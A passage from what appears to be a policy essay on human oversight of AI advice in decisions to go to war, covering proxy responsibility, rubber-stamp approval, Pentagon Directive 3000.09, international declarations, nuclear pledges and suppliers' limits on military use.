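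Experts can be wrong together, as most American intelligence agencies were about Iraq's weapons. Yee-Kuang Heng, a professor of public policy in Tokyo, therefore wants governments to set up a "challenge function" that routinely questions AI-assisted analysis before any crisis begins. Israeli military intelligence created a devil's-advocate unit after Egypt and Syria surprised it in 1973, but Hamas still surprised it in October 2023. Such a unit can raise doubts but can't make anyone act on them. It is also easy to cut, as happened to the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists before Minab.

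In a democracy, experts can't take the decision to go to war away from elected leaders. A prime minister who does whatever a panel of generals recommends has given up her judgement much as one who obeys software has, although generals, unlike software, can answer for their advice.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht worries that when tools are opaque and many people are involved, it is impossible to attribute a machine's decision to any one person. She proposes "proxy responsibility", in which somebody takes responsibility for the decisions of an agent that can't bear it. A government would create an AI oversight body to advise on the use of force, with experts in law, ethics and technology as well as developers and decision-makers. This would make it possible to say in advance which individuals answer for the machine.

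People can accept some kinds of responsibility by signing a form. The head of such a body can promise to explain a failure, to resign or to accept a legal penalty. But signing can't make her blameworthy, because blame depends on what she knew and did. If her staff tested a tool as well as anyone could have and it still raised a false alarm, she may have to resign even though she did nothing wrong.

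She has good reason to test it carefully if the promise comes with the power to see the test results and stop ministers from using a tool, and if she would lose her job over an error she should have caught. If she had the blame without those powers, she would be safest attaching so many warnings to every forecast that no failure could be her fault, and ministers would soon stop reading them.

The arrangement could even give ministers a better excuse. The defence minister who said that the system had made the call could now say that the oversight body had approved the system, and the body's members, unlike the system, can bear responsibility. To prevent this, the body should answer only for the quality of the advice and how it reached the cabinet. In an abstract published by BISA (2025), Sienknecht concedes that "a substitute is never as good as the original".

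### When human approval is a formality

Nearly all official promises rely on a human in the loop. Critics reply that this can provide moral cover, because a signature makes a decision look considered even when nobody has considered it. Filler compares layers of computation and confidence scores to a "moral car wash", which lets leaders experience violence as technically authorised rather than as their own. Küsters and Conradie, in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, argue that incentives, automation bias and political pressure undermine existing oversight, even though it nominally keeps a human in the loop. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that people can't be counted on to correct a system's errors in time during a fast-moving fight, because they have the same limited information as the system and much less capacity to process it.

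Human approval can be worth much more than an officer's 20-second check of a name. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He had only minutes, but he knew that the system was new, he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He was also free to disagree with the computer, although his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log. Without that knowledge or that freedom, he might have passed the warning on.

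The value of approval therefore depends on time, information and freedom to refuse. Drinkall similarly treats "meaningful human deliberation" as a precondition of meaningful human control. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls the phrase "human in the loop" "too thin" and sets four conditions for real authority. Staff must be able to reject an output without disrupting their work, and see which model, data and rules produced it. Ambiguous or serious cases must go automatically to a higher level, and no output may trigger an attack by itself. These conditions are sensible, but none sets a minimum time, so a system could meet all four and still give its users only 20 seconds to decide.

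An army could test whether its reviewers add anything. Airport scanners sometimes show security staff fake images of weapons inside real luggage, to see whether they notice. In a realistic exercise, an army could similarly slip 30 files on known civilians into a list of targets. A reviewer who catches one wrong name in ten would miss all 30 only about 4% of the time:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

So if an officer approves every one of them, the army has good evidence that her approval is close to worthless under those conditions. It could then give her twice as much time and repeat the test.

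*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the demand for control fits badly with highly autonomous machines because it assumes close human supervision. The paper prefers "command", in which a commander sets the purpose and the acceptable risk and leaves the details to others. This at least directs attention to people like the colonel who accepted a 10% error rate. But armies can command this way because a lieutenant who understands the purpose can object to a bad plan and can answer for what he did. Hepworth and colleagues judge that several principles of this style of command apply to machines only in some contexts. A commander who relies on software has to make sure somebody else raises the objections.

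### What governments have promised

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The department's summary says that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A program that warns a president to expect an attack does not select targets, so it fits none of these categories.

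On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to use their judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, from the same month, would instead write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. A statute is worth having because a president can't rewrite it in 90 days. But phrases like these don't specify how much time or information a person needs, so they wouldn't clearly rule out a 20-second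 review.

American allies use other wordings. The Cove identifies three policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners and offers five draft procedures for units to use until they have formal doctrine. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues.

Erskine and Miller argue that international negotiators focus too narrowly on weapons and have rarely discussed AI's role in decisions to go to war. They suggest this is because advice given in a capital seems remote from any killing, the same software has harmless civilian uses, and governments keep these deliberations secret and dislike outside limits on them.

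One of Erskine and Miller's examples is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and 51 countries had joined by that November. The declaration covers military AI capabilities in general and calls for states to train the people who use them, partly to reduce automation bias, so it is a little unfair of Erskine and Miller to read it as a document about weapons. But the body of law it singles out is the law on the conduct of war, and it offers no guidance on deciding whether to start a war.

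The Blueprint for Action of 2024 comes closer. It came out of a summit in Seoul on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), and 61 states supported it, including the United States. It mentions the UN Charter and the risk that AI could lower the threshold of conflict. Support fell at the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

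The UN General Assembly has also begun to consider military uses of AI other than weapons. In resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, it asked the Secretary-General to gather views on them. His report of June 2025 summarises the recommendations of Erskine's group. A follow-up resolution in December 2025 provided for informal exchanges among states in Geneva during 2026. Such talks could eventually produce rules, but neither resolution sets binding limits on how a government uses AI advice.

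Erskine and Miller are therefore mostly right, although the gap is narrower than their phrase suggests. An attack that breaches the Charter is unlawful whatever advice led to it. But governments lack an agreed rule on how to handle the advice, and other states would struggle to check whether anyone followed one. Küsters and Conradie call for commitments that can be verified internationally. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily find out how long a president spent questioning a forecast. A national parliament has a better chance, because it can demand records and question ministers.

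### Pledges about nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easiest to agree about nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to maintain human control over decisions to use them, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in November 2024. The United States also promised, in planning guidance from that year, to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" extends the promise from launching missiles to the advice that comes before.

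Yet an analyst who forwards an AI-generated warning is a human in the loop, and so is a president who orders a launch because of it. Erskine and Miller note that in the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and they fear this role could shrink to endorsing a machine's output. The pledges rule out a machine that launches by itself, which hardly any government wanted. States agree less on going further. When the General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, the United States and Russia voted against it.

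### Can suppliers set limits?

The companies that build the models could refuse to sell them for some purposes, but they have mostly become more permissive. Erskine and Miller report that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, while keeping its ban on developing weapons. Google removed its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Meta kept a ban in its public policy but let defence partners use its models under looser terms.

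Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a supplier could insist on limits to military use. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). In August 2026 a court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional, but in September a federal appeals court upheld this one by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

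So far the test suggests that one company can't impose limits on a government that can punish it and buy from its rivals. Even if Anthropic had succeeded, a commander could have used Claude to help choose a thousand targets, approved each one in seconds and stayed within both limits.

Deeks proposes a different use for contracts, in which defence ministries require suppliers to show them a system's data, training and limitations. A prime minister who asks how often the system raises false alarms is more likely to get an answer if the contract requires this disclosure, though a government could still use the system badly.
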